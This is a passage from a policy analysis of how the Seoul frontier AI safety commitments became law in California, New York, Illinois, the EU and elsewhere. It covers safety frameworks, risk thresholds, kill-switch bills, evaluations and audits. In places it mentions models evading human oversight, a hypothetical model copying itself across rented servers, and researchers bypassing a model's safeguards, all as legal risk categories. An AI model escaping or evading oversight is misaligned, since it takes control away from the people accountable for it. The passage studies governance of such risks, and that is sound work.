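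Not all eleven frameworks can be credited to Seoul. Anthropic published its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and according to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. Few companies followed later. A 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with frameworks, one more than the list.

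The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter standard and reported, nine days after the Paris summit opened, that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every component of the promise. Meta and xAI had published documents, so the assessment covered content as well as publication.

The group's Seoul Commitment Tracker gives each company a letter grade based on a reviewer's opinion of its commitments as written and, where there is evidence, of whether it has carried them out. This is a reasonable way to judge documents with no common format, though it combines drafting and conduct in one grade. Anthropic received the highest grade among the leading developers, a B–. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which grades companies separately and is also cited by CSIS, was also critical, calling the industry "fundamentally unprepared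 for its own stated goals".

### The duty in the state laws and the EU Code

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework on its website. The RAISE Act uses the same words, as does the Senate's version of Illinois's SB 315, which the General Assembly published before the governor signed the act. The enacted Illinois law closely tracks the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

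| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 (Senate version) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must write one | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Large frontier developers, from January 1, 2028 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk |
| Required content | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics | How it "approaches" the same ten topics | A "state-of-the-art" account of how it assesses, accepts and reduces systemic risks |
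| Review | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if the framework may be inadequate or the signatory may have departed from it |
| Changes | Publish material changes and a justification within 30 days | Same | Same | Changelog explaining how and why |
| Who sees it | The public, minus redactions | The public, minus redactions | The public, minus redactions; auditors see everything | The EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary |

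The ten topics in the state laws cover most of what the companies promised to explain in Seoul. A developer must describe how it uses recognized standards, sets thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. It must also explain how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to safety incidents, organizes its internal governance, and updates the framework. The last topic is the risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

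The clause lists subjects but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer that rarely hires outside assessors can satisfy it by describing that practice. New York's "in detail" probably rules out a one-sentence answer, though no court has interpreted it and the act does not take effect until January. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the required level of detail among the choices California still faces as it puts SB 53 into practice.

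The Code requires more. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must justify the criteria by which it decides that a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached, a forecast that none of the state laws requires. It must explain whether governments and other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed. The signatory must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before putting that model on the market.

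All three state laws allow redactions on the same grounds: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws. In Seoul, the companies had reserved a similar right to withhold risky or commercially sensitive details. The states added that a developer must describe in the public version, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years.

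### How a company's own words become enforceable

The states require each company to write its own safety rules for frontier models and penalize it for breaking them.

Suppose a developer's framework says it will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release. SB 53 doesn't require that test, but once the framework is in force, a developer that skips the test violates the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. With each new model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing the risk assessments it made under the framework, their results, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A developer that skipped the test would have to either omit it from the report, where a careful reader may notice that it is missing, or falsely claim to have done it.

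That claim would break a separate rule. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework. A frontier developer of any size may not make such a statement about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages them. This second ban covers any public statement, such as an interview or a blog post. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. As with late incident reports, the civil penalty applies only to large developers.

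Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it became law. It wrote that companies would be accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties", and that the requirements would formalize what it and others already did.

The arrangement also gives companies a reason to promise less, because vague wording carries no penalty as long as the document covers the ten topics.

### Whistleblowers

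Outsiders can seldom see whether a company's engineers follow its published safety framework. California's legislators addressed this by protecting employees who report violations, which the companies had not promised to do in Seoul. CSIS compared nine governance frameworks and found that only the Seoul Commitments and the final RAISE Act lack such protection.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public, or punish them for doing so. Departing from the company's own framework violates the act, so the protections extend to employees who report it. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal,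 the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter.

The protection does not extend to engineers outside the safety teams. They are not "covered employees," so one who notices a breach must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

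Illinois has whistleblower protections like California's, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's legislators included such protections in earlier drafts but removed them from the final act. New York will therefore enforce nearly the same framework duty with less help from the people best placed to see a breach. The EU has a general whistleblowing directive, but the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter thought gaps remained and recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated channel that accepts anonymous reports.

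### Can a company simply weaken its framework?

The state laws forbid a company from departing from its framework but not from making it less demanding, so a company that expects to break its framework can change it first. Anthropic, which has the oldest of these policies, made its own less demanding within two months of SB 53 taking effect.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets public goals rather than "hard commitments",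 and Risk Reports every three to six months. Outside experts must review those reports in some circumstances, though Anthropic said its models at the time did not yet require this.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its capability levels had proved more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards in the old policy, such as protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said it could have defined the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

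The rewrite did not by itself break SB 53, because the Responsible Scaling Policy was not Anthropic's legal framework. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and other regulations, and announced that the older policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The law's duty to follow a framework and justify changes to it applies to the compliance document. The ban on false statements about managing catastrophic risk still covers the voluntary policy, but a company that openly withdraws a promise has probably not lied about it.

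The objection is therefore stronger than its usual form, because a company that keeps its most ambitious promises out of its legal framework can drop them without weakening that framework. If Anthropic had included its promises there, it could still have lawfully made the same change by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. The explanation it posted on the day of the rewrite would very likely have been a sufficient justification.

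The counterargument is that a company can no longer weaken its commitments without disclosing it. In the same announcement, Anthropic argued that SB 53 prevented commitments from being "abandoned quietly" as competition intensified. The companies had already promised in Seoul to explain such changes, and SB 53 adds a deadline for doing so and a fine for failing to.

Public explanations do have value, as Anthropic's record shows. According to its log of policy versions, the company finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after its three-month limit. The next version of the policy extended the limit to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, it changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Critics can cite both changes because Anthropic disclosed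 them. Some revisions strengthened the policy. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

But the reply has limits. The statute requires a justification only for "material" changes, and the company is the first to judge what is material. Anthropic called the footnote change minor. No regulator has to approve the justification, and because the developer has 30 days to publish, the public may learn of a change after it has taken effect. The rule should prevent companies from weakening their frameworks without telling the public, and it may deter some changes that would look bad in print, but it does not stop a company that is willing to explain itself.

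The EU's Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to keep their frameworks at least "state-of-the-art". The Commission could object to a revision that fell behind other developers' practice, however well the company explained it. The requirement would help less if every leading developer weakened its framework for the same reasons, because the state of the art would fall too.

### Documents written for the law

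OpenAI has also separated its legal document from its voluntary one. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's Code. The company said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law.

OpenAI's twenty-page *Frontier Governance Framework* matches the company's practices to California's and Europe's rules. For California, the document is the company's frontier AI framework, and for Europe it is the public summary of a fuller one. OpenAI's American company is responsible for complying in California, and its Irish subsidiary is responsible for complying with the Code. The definition of severe harm includes California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage, and the description of losing control of a model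 repeats the California statute's list of crimes, from murder to theft. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least every 12 months and to publish the reasons for material changes within 30 days.

OpenAI's legal department oversees updates and decides which are necessary, and parts of the text are hedged accordingly. OpenAI "may solicit" input from outside experts, and "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations between full ones. A prosecutor would struggle to show that a company had violated either provision. Other passages are firmer, and one of them, on risk tiers, is the basis for the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI broke SB 53.

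Because OpenAI uses one document for both sets of rules, California's Attorney General could, on the face of SB 53, enforce promises that OpenAI made to meet European rules. SB 53 penalizes departures from the framework and does not limit the penalties to the parts that California required. OpenAI's framework covers harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections, which is a systemic risk under the Code but not a catastrophic risk under any of the three state laws. However, OpenAI left little to enforce on manipulation, since it calls its approach "exploratory".

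After the Seoul summit, METR counted Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework among the published frameworks. Both are still voluntary. California can enforce only the newer documents that the two companies wrote with its statute in mind.

### Outcome by jurisdiction

| Jurisdiction | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California | Kept | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the Attorney General can sue |
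| New York | Kept, from January 1, 2027 | Same duty, with a requirement to describe practices "in detail" |
| Illinois | Kept, from January 1, 2028 | Same duty, with a yearly compliance audit |
| European Union | Moved to guidance | The Code calls for a framework; the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk, but not to publish such a document |
| South Korea | Narrowed | Operators of the largest models may have to run a risk management plan, but they report to the ministry and not to the public |
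| United States (federal) | Dropped | No federal law requires a framework |
| United Kingdom | Dropped | No statute requires a framework |

One could dispute the label "kept" for the three states, because their laws exempt developers with revenues of $500 million or less and define catastrophe more narrowly than Seoul's "severe risks". But the Seoul promise also applied only to frontier models and let each company decide which risks were severe, so a framework that satisfies SB 53 would also have satisfied the Seoul wording on publication. The duty to comply with the framework, backed by a fine, goes further than the pledge.

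The British verdict could also be disputed because the UK government still hosts the Seoul Commitments on a page labeled "Guidance". However, that page only reproduces the promise and contains no advice for companies on keeping it.

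## Risk thresholds and the promise to stop

In Seoul, each company agreed that its safety framework would set a level of severe risk it considers intolerable (Commitment II) and require it to hold back any model it cannot keep below that level (Commitment IV). None of the five laws requires a company to have such a rule.

### Company limits, shared limits and compute thresholds

Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. This exceeds the compute threshold in all five laws, which determines whether the laws apply but doesn't measure danger. The company then finds in testing that the model can guide an untrained person through making a pathogen. If the company's framework names that ability, the model has crossed the company's own risk threshold, and the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. A rival with a looser framework could still release an equally capable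 model. A limit agreed between governments would remove that difference by applying equally to both companies.

At the end of the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would establish "thresholds of risk beyond which they won't release their models". Countries, she said, would work together on "thresholds where risks become severe".

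Under Commitment IV, in AGORA's copy, a company may continue developing and deploying a model only if it assesses that the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, would stay below its threshold. A dangerous capability alone is therefore not enough to trigger the stop, since good safeguards may keep the risk below the threshold. The company can define its threshold by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, provided that someone can assess whether the model has breached it.

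Under Commitment II, thresholds should "align with relevant international agreements to which their home governments are party". This clause could have tied these private limits to public ones, but in May 2024 no such agreement set a limit on AI risk. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons forbid states from making the weapons, but they do not define how much help from an AI model is too much. The ministers who met in Seoul the day after the companies made these commitments planned to work on that question.

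### The shared thresholds that never arrived

The plan is in paragraph W3 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Ministers hoped that, before the Paris summit, they could work with companies, civil society and academics to develop proposals on the thresholds and the capabilities that could pose severe risks.

The UK government announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". This was firmer than the ministers' text, which does not describe the thresholds as shared or commit anyone to adopting them. Even a successful proposal would have marked the point where a risk becomes severe, which is not necessarily where a company must stop.

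The Paris statement contained no proposals on thresholds, and the topic seems to have faded before the summit opened. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (January 2025), Dennis, Clifford and colleagues listed three earlier initiatives that needed progress updates in Paris: the companies' safety frameworks, the International AI Safety Report and the network of safety institutes. They did not mention shared thresholds, although they wanted governments to account for what they had promised at Bletchley and Seoul. The omission is weak evidence, since they were choosing priorities rather than listing every commitment.

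No summit since Seoul has produced a shared threshold. Officials may have drafted proposals in private, but none reached a summit text.

Work on the companies' own limits also continued. In November 2024, the British safety institute and the research organization GovAI held a conference where companies gave detailed updates on their frameworks, according to Dennis and colleagues, whose article GovAI published. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has also published material on setting thresholds. Its members can agree on common practice but cannot commit a government to anything.

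The ministers had given safety institutes the more technical job of sharing good practice and evaluation datasets and working together on testing guidelines. Better tests show more reliably whether a model has crossed a limit, but governments would still have to decide where to set that limit.

### Stop clauses in the state bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement that became known as the kill switch. According to CSIS, this requirement was one of the bill's most controversial provisions and went well beyond anything the EU AI Act's negotiators had considered.

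A kill switch lets a developer turn off a model that already exists, whereas Commitment IV keeps the developer from building or releasing the model in the first place. Even with a perfect switch, a company could still release a model it should have held back. SB 1047 separately barred developers from making a covered model available if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm.

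Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In the passage of his veto message that CSIS quotes, he objected that the bill's focus on "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove equally dangerous. On its own, that objection would support a broader law. The law he signed a year later still covers only models above a compute threshold, and it has neither the kill switch nor the release ban. The quoted objection therefore does not explain why those two provisions disappeared, and the industry's opposition to SB 1047 is a better explanation.

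New York came closer to enacting a stop rule. The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A separate clause required appropriate safeguards against that risk.

This ban was stricter than Commitment IV because a court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable, whereas the Seoul commitment let each company decide how much risk was too much. The Attorney General could have sought a fine and an injunction, which might have stopped a release. The ban was looser in that it did not cover development. The bill's definition of "deploy" excluded training and evaluation but included a developer's other uses of its own model, so a company could have lawfully trained a dangerous model but not used it in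 its own work.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under the heading of strict liability as one of the main differences from California's bill. Strict liability normally means liability without fault. The word "unreasonable" suggests a milder standard, since a developer could have argued that its safeguards made the remaining risk reasonable.

This version was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, ninety days after Governor Hochul signed it, but she did not sign the amendment until March 27. New York may therefore have formally banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models for about a week.

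The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the whole article. The new article has no ban and no general duty to have adequate safeguards. Instead, a developer must describe how it handles "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has the same clause. Both laws require developers to explain how they make the decision, but neither requires a particular decision.

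The legislators did keep one sentence about restraint. In the findings at the start of both laws, they acknowledge that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". A legislature uses findings to explain why it acted, and nobody can sue a developer for failing to live up to them.

### Europe's rule on proceeding

Unlike the American state laws, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice allows a signatory to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if the company has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or the company reasonably expects them to become so soon, it must act before going further. It can add safeguards, restrict the release, or withdraw or recall the model.

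The company still sets the limit, as it did under the Seoul commitments. It normally does this by defining measurable tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. But the European Commission now receives the company's reasoning and can challenge it.

The AI Act itself requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risk but does not say that they must stop if mitigation fails. Under Article 93, however, the Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. This power comes fairly close to the "mandatory shutdown authority" that CSIS reports European legislators never entertained, though CSIS may be right if the phrase means a switch that turns off every copy of a model.

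### Dangerous capabilities and the size of a catastrophe

Any rule about intolerable risk must specify what could go wrong and how badly. The ministers in Seoul named two dangerous capabilities without quantifying the harm, while American legislators made a longer list and included figures.

| Text | What the model might do | How much harm |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Meaningfully help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons; evade human oversight | "Severe", with no figure |
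| California, SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; commit cyberattacks or serious crimes with little human control | Mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage, or other grave harm to public safety |
| New York, RAISE Act, first version, 2025 | Help with the same four kinds of weapon; act without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage |
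| California, SB 53, and New York, final RAISE Act | Give expert-level help with the same weapons; commit a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; evade control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
| EU Code of Practice | Help with the same weapons; cyber offense; loss of control; harmful manipulation | No figure |

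CSIS reports that Illinois uses the same figures as California and also covers loss of control. The CSIS summary of the American definitions mentions only deaths, but the California and New York texts also count serious injuries, which makes their casualty thresholds much easier to reach.

The statutes' weapons provisions are mostly broader than the ministers' text. They add radiological and nuclear weapons, and they apply whether or not the person receiving help works for a state. But the standard of help may be higher. The ministers were worried about a model that could "meaningfully assist" someone, while California and New York require "expert-level assistance", so a model that takes a beginner halfway to a weapon could meet only the ministers' test. Both states also exclude information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form.

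The statutes treat evasion of human oversight more narrowly than the ministers did. The ministers considered a model's ability or tendency to evade oversight a possible severe risk in itself. In California and New York, evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could foreseeably contribute to harm on the scale shown in the table. A model that escaped and copied itself across rented servers would fit the ministers' description, but a prosecutor would still have to show that it could foreseeably contribute to such harm. Both laws address deception separately, among the incidents that developers must report.

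All the American definitions include cyberattacks, but the ministers did not mention them in their two paragraphs on severe risks. The governments at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity six months earlier.

New York's amendment broadened the definition in some ways and narrowed it in others. It lowered the casualty threshold, added loss of control and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes, dropped the requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. But it also required the harm to come from a single incident and replaced a broad reference to crimes with a short list. Overall, a risk can probably qualify as catastrophic more easily under the final act than under the first version, but the legal consequences are much weaker.

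CSIS compares the American definitions with the EU's "serious incident", which includes the death of one person, to show how much wider the EU's approach is. That comparison needs care because the EU term defines what a developer must report after it happens, not the level of risk at which a developer must hold back a model. For that level, the Code relies on each company's own criteria, with no minimum number of casualties.

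### Stopping a model by government order

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of the model's ability to find security flaws in software, and gave access only to a limited set of vetted organizations. CSIS considered this consistent with the Seoul pledge to withhold models that pose unacceptable risks, but entirely dependent on Anthropic's good will, since no authority could have compelled the decision.

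Two months later, in June, the federal government did interrupt access to a frontier model, using a law written for other purposes. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's account in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls before the end of the month.

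American officials can therefore take a frontier model off the market, at least briefly, without any agreed risk threshold. The June order worked faster than a lawsuit under the first RAISE Act could have. But developers cannot plan for such orders, because no published standard specifies what will trigger one.

On July 23, 2026, members of the House introduced two bills that would create a specific power to stop a model. Neither has become law. Representatives Ted Lieu (a Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Republican) proposed to require kill switches in the most powerful models and to let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in emergencies such as a loss of control. According to Roll Call, a company could face penalties of up to $2 million a day for not having a switch and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The bill came days after news of the attack on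 Hugging Face. CSIS had concluded, in an analysis covering events through June, that the kill switch had lost traction.

The other bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies as H.R. 9925. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Unlike New York's ban, this power would cover development. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. Licensed outside assessors would examine the very largest developers. If they found that a model's inadequate safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to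 refer the model to the Secretary.

Unlike the state laws, the FRONTIER Act also defines an acceptable level of risk. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A sufficiently useful model could therefore justify a higher risk, whereas a company following Seoul Commitment IV would hold back any model above its risk threshold, however useful.

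The bills are unlikely to pass. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

### Can disclosure replace a limit?

California's legislators argued in their findings that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and that reporting would alert the government to emerging dangers. A stronger, practical argument for disclosure is that nobody has known where to set a fixed limit. The ministers in Seoul conceded that they needed more empirical data, and even Anthropic, with years of practice, had trouble with its own capability levels. A legislature that set a numerical limit in 2024 could easily have chosen a bad one.

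A flexible standard also creates uncertainty. Under New York's first version, a developer might have learned what "unreasonable" meant only from a judge, after releasing its model. When companies have to publish their thresholds, outsiders can compare them, and a later legislature can adopt the ones that have worked. The ban on materially false statements gives readers some reason to believe what companies publish.

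Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against relying on disclosure. The advocacy group preferred New York's original ban because it would provide recourse against companies that fail to protect the public. It also wanted federal agencies to be able to set and enforce formal standards that draw on the industry's existing promises. This partly answers the worry about fixed numbers, since an agency can revise a standard as the evidence improves. However, New York removed its ban four months after the paper appeared.

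Disclosure rules work well when readers can protect themselves, as when a shopper reads a label and buys something else. But most of the people an AI-assisted pathogen might kill are not the developer's customers, and reading its risk threshold would not let them delay a release. Under SB 53, a company could probably state openly that it will release any model comparable to one its competitors have released.

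CSIS overstates what a ban can do when it concludes that "only a legally binding regime can guarantee such restraint". Under New York's first version, the developer would still have been the first to judge its own model, and the Attorney General would have needed to learn of the danger in time to seek an injunction. CSIS also cites a warning in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that sophisticated attackers can often bypass current safeguards, so a developer could sincerely but wrongly believe that a risk was acceptable. The ban would still have helped by giving a company's lawyers a reason to side with its safety team before a release.

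Disclosure is a reasonable substitute for a fixed number as long as nobody can defend a particular number, but not for the promise to stop, because a company can describe its decision process in full and then release the model anyway. A legislature could enforce that promise without choosing a number by requiring each company's framework to include a limit the company sets and a rule against exceeding it. The EU's Code takes roughly this approach, but the American state laws do not.

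### Outcomes for limits and stopping

The ministers' plan for thresholds at the international level counts as dropped. The companies' two promises fared differently from each other.

| Jurisdiction | Setting limits on risk (Commitment II) | Not developing or deploying above them (Commitment IV) |
|---|---|---|
| California | Narrowed: thresholds identify dangerous capabilities, not intolerable risk | Turned into disclosure: developers describe how they decide whether to deploy |
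| New York | Narrowed, from January 1, 2027 | Turned into disclosure, after legislators removed a ban |
| Illinois | Narrowed, from January 1, 2028 | Turned into disclosure |
| European Union | Moved to guidance: the Code calls for risk tiers or other criteria | Moved to guidance: the Code allows signatories to proceed only if risk is acceptable |
| South Korea | Dropped: the act provides for risk management but sets no duty to define a limit | Dropped as a company duty, though the ministry can suspend a dangerous service |
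| United States (federal) | Dropped | Dropped, with two bills pending |
| United Kingdom | Dropped | Dropped |

In California, a company could still make Commitment IV enforceable against itself by writing a firm rule against release into its legal framework, but the legally safest course is to leave such a rule out.

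## Dangerous capability evaluations and independent audits

A risk threshold is of little use unless someone checks whether a model has crossed it. In Seoul Commitment I, the companies agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout the life cycle and to consider the results of internal and outside evaluations, as appropriate. The EU turned this into a duty to test models. The American states let each company choose its method, though Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks.

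### Testing a model and auditing its developer

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help to make a biological weapon. The developer can run the test itself or give outside evaluators access to the model. A compliance audit may not involve testing the model at all; an outsider reads the developer's records and questions its staff to see whether it has followed its own framework or the law.

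Suppose a company's framework promises a biology test before every release and treats a score above 60% as dangerous. Its staff test a new model, Heron, which scores 45%, and the company releases it. An outside evaluator then gives Heron web search and ten attempts at each question, and it scores 75%. The next year, a compliance auditor finds that the company ran the test on time, applied the 60% limit and published the result. The auditor gives the company a clean report, although Heron is dangerous by the company's own standard. A company with a harmless model could also fail an audit because it forgot to run a test.

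Writers on these laws often blur the difference between auditing a developer's compliance and testing its models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first to mandate independent safety audits "of frontier AI models", but the auditors will check whether developers comply with the framework rules. CSIS discusses the same audit under third-party evaluations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" for all work in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. An umbrella term is convenient, but legislators who vote for an audit may believe someone will test the model.

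### Where the law requires a test

In Commitment I, the companies promised to assess risk, considering what a model can do, where people will use it and how well its safeguards work. Dangerous-capability testing is one way to do this, but a company could in principle do it without running any such tests.

The EU AI Act gives developers less discretion. Article 55 requires them to evaluate models with systemic risk using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. CSIS notes that the evaluation may be internal or external, so a company can use its own staff to meet the requirement.

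The Code of Practice requires signatories' evaluations to be at least state-of-the-art, and requires their testers to draw out a model's abilities about as well as a realistic attacker could. Heron's developer would have trouble showing that it met this standard, because it tested the model without web search and with only one attempt at each question.

Like Commitment I, South Korea's AI Basic Act covers risks throughout the life cycle. It requires operators of systems above the compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate those risks and send the results to the science ministry. The act doesn't require a capability evaluation, so an operator might be able to comply with a written assessment alone.

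In the American state laws, the duty to assess risk comes from the definition of a framework. According to Morrison Foerster, Illinois defines a framework as documented protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A large developer must implement the protocols it writes, so it needs some procedure for assessing catastrophic risk, but that procedure need not include a test.

Those choices shape the transparency report that accompanies each new model. If the framework doesn't call for a biology test, the company has none to summarize. Large developers must also send the Illinois authorities a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

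| Jurisdiction | Must the developer assess risk? | Must it test the model? | Who sees the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes | Yes, including adversarial testing | The European Commission; the public may get a summary |
| South Korea | Yes, for systems above the compute threshold | The act doesn't specify | The science ministry |
| California, New York and Illinois | Yes, if it is a large developer, by a method it chooses | Only if its own framework promises a test | The public, in summary |

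Some companies had little to summarize before these laws took effect. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS cites, only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Others may have run such tests without reporting them. But if a company doesn't test, requiring it to summarize its assessments will mostly reveal the lack of testing.

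### Outsiders in the drafts

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to undergo an annual compliance audit. After the veto, Newsom commissioned the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which appeared in June 2025 and, according to CSIS, proposed that independent experts evaluate models. The next month, legislators added to SB 53 a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator, but removed it before passage.

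SB 53 retains only a duty to disclose. A large developer must describe its use of outside assessors in its framework and report their involvement with each model, but a developer that uses none can say so. New York's legislators ended up with the same rule after removing a clause from the RAISE Act that would have made outside assessment mandatory.

CSIS says these clauses are fragile because of industry opposition, but it doesn't name the companies that objected or describe their arguments. Its account therefore explains the pressure on legislators better than the legislators' own reasons.

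The removal left a gap in California's design. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi and colleagues, traces the logic of SB 53 to the report that Newsom commissioned. Under that logic, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. Without mandatory outside auditors, verification falls largely to state officials and is the weaker part of the design. The paper says California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

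In Europe, the argument was over the Code's requirement for outside evaluation, which its drafters kept with exceptions. CSIS reports that the industry objected that the clause went beyond the AI Act. It did, because the Act allows internal evaluation. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework", since he was concerned about whether their results could be trusted.

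The audit duty in Illinois, the only state that enacted a mandatory clause, is binding but involves less searching scrutiny than the voluntary Code. An Illinois auditor checks a company's compliance, while an outside evaluator under the Code tests the model itself. CSIS infers from the drafts that some state legislators may be comfortable with more aggressive rules than European policymakers are, but this difference makes that doubtful, at least for Illinois.

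Other states have not settled whether to require outside review either. According to CSIS, Michigan's H.B. 4668 would require it, while Massachusetts's S. 2630 would make it optional. The Michigan bill was not close to passage in mid-2026.

### The Illinois audit

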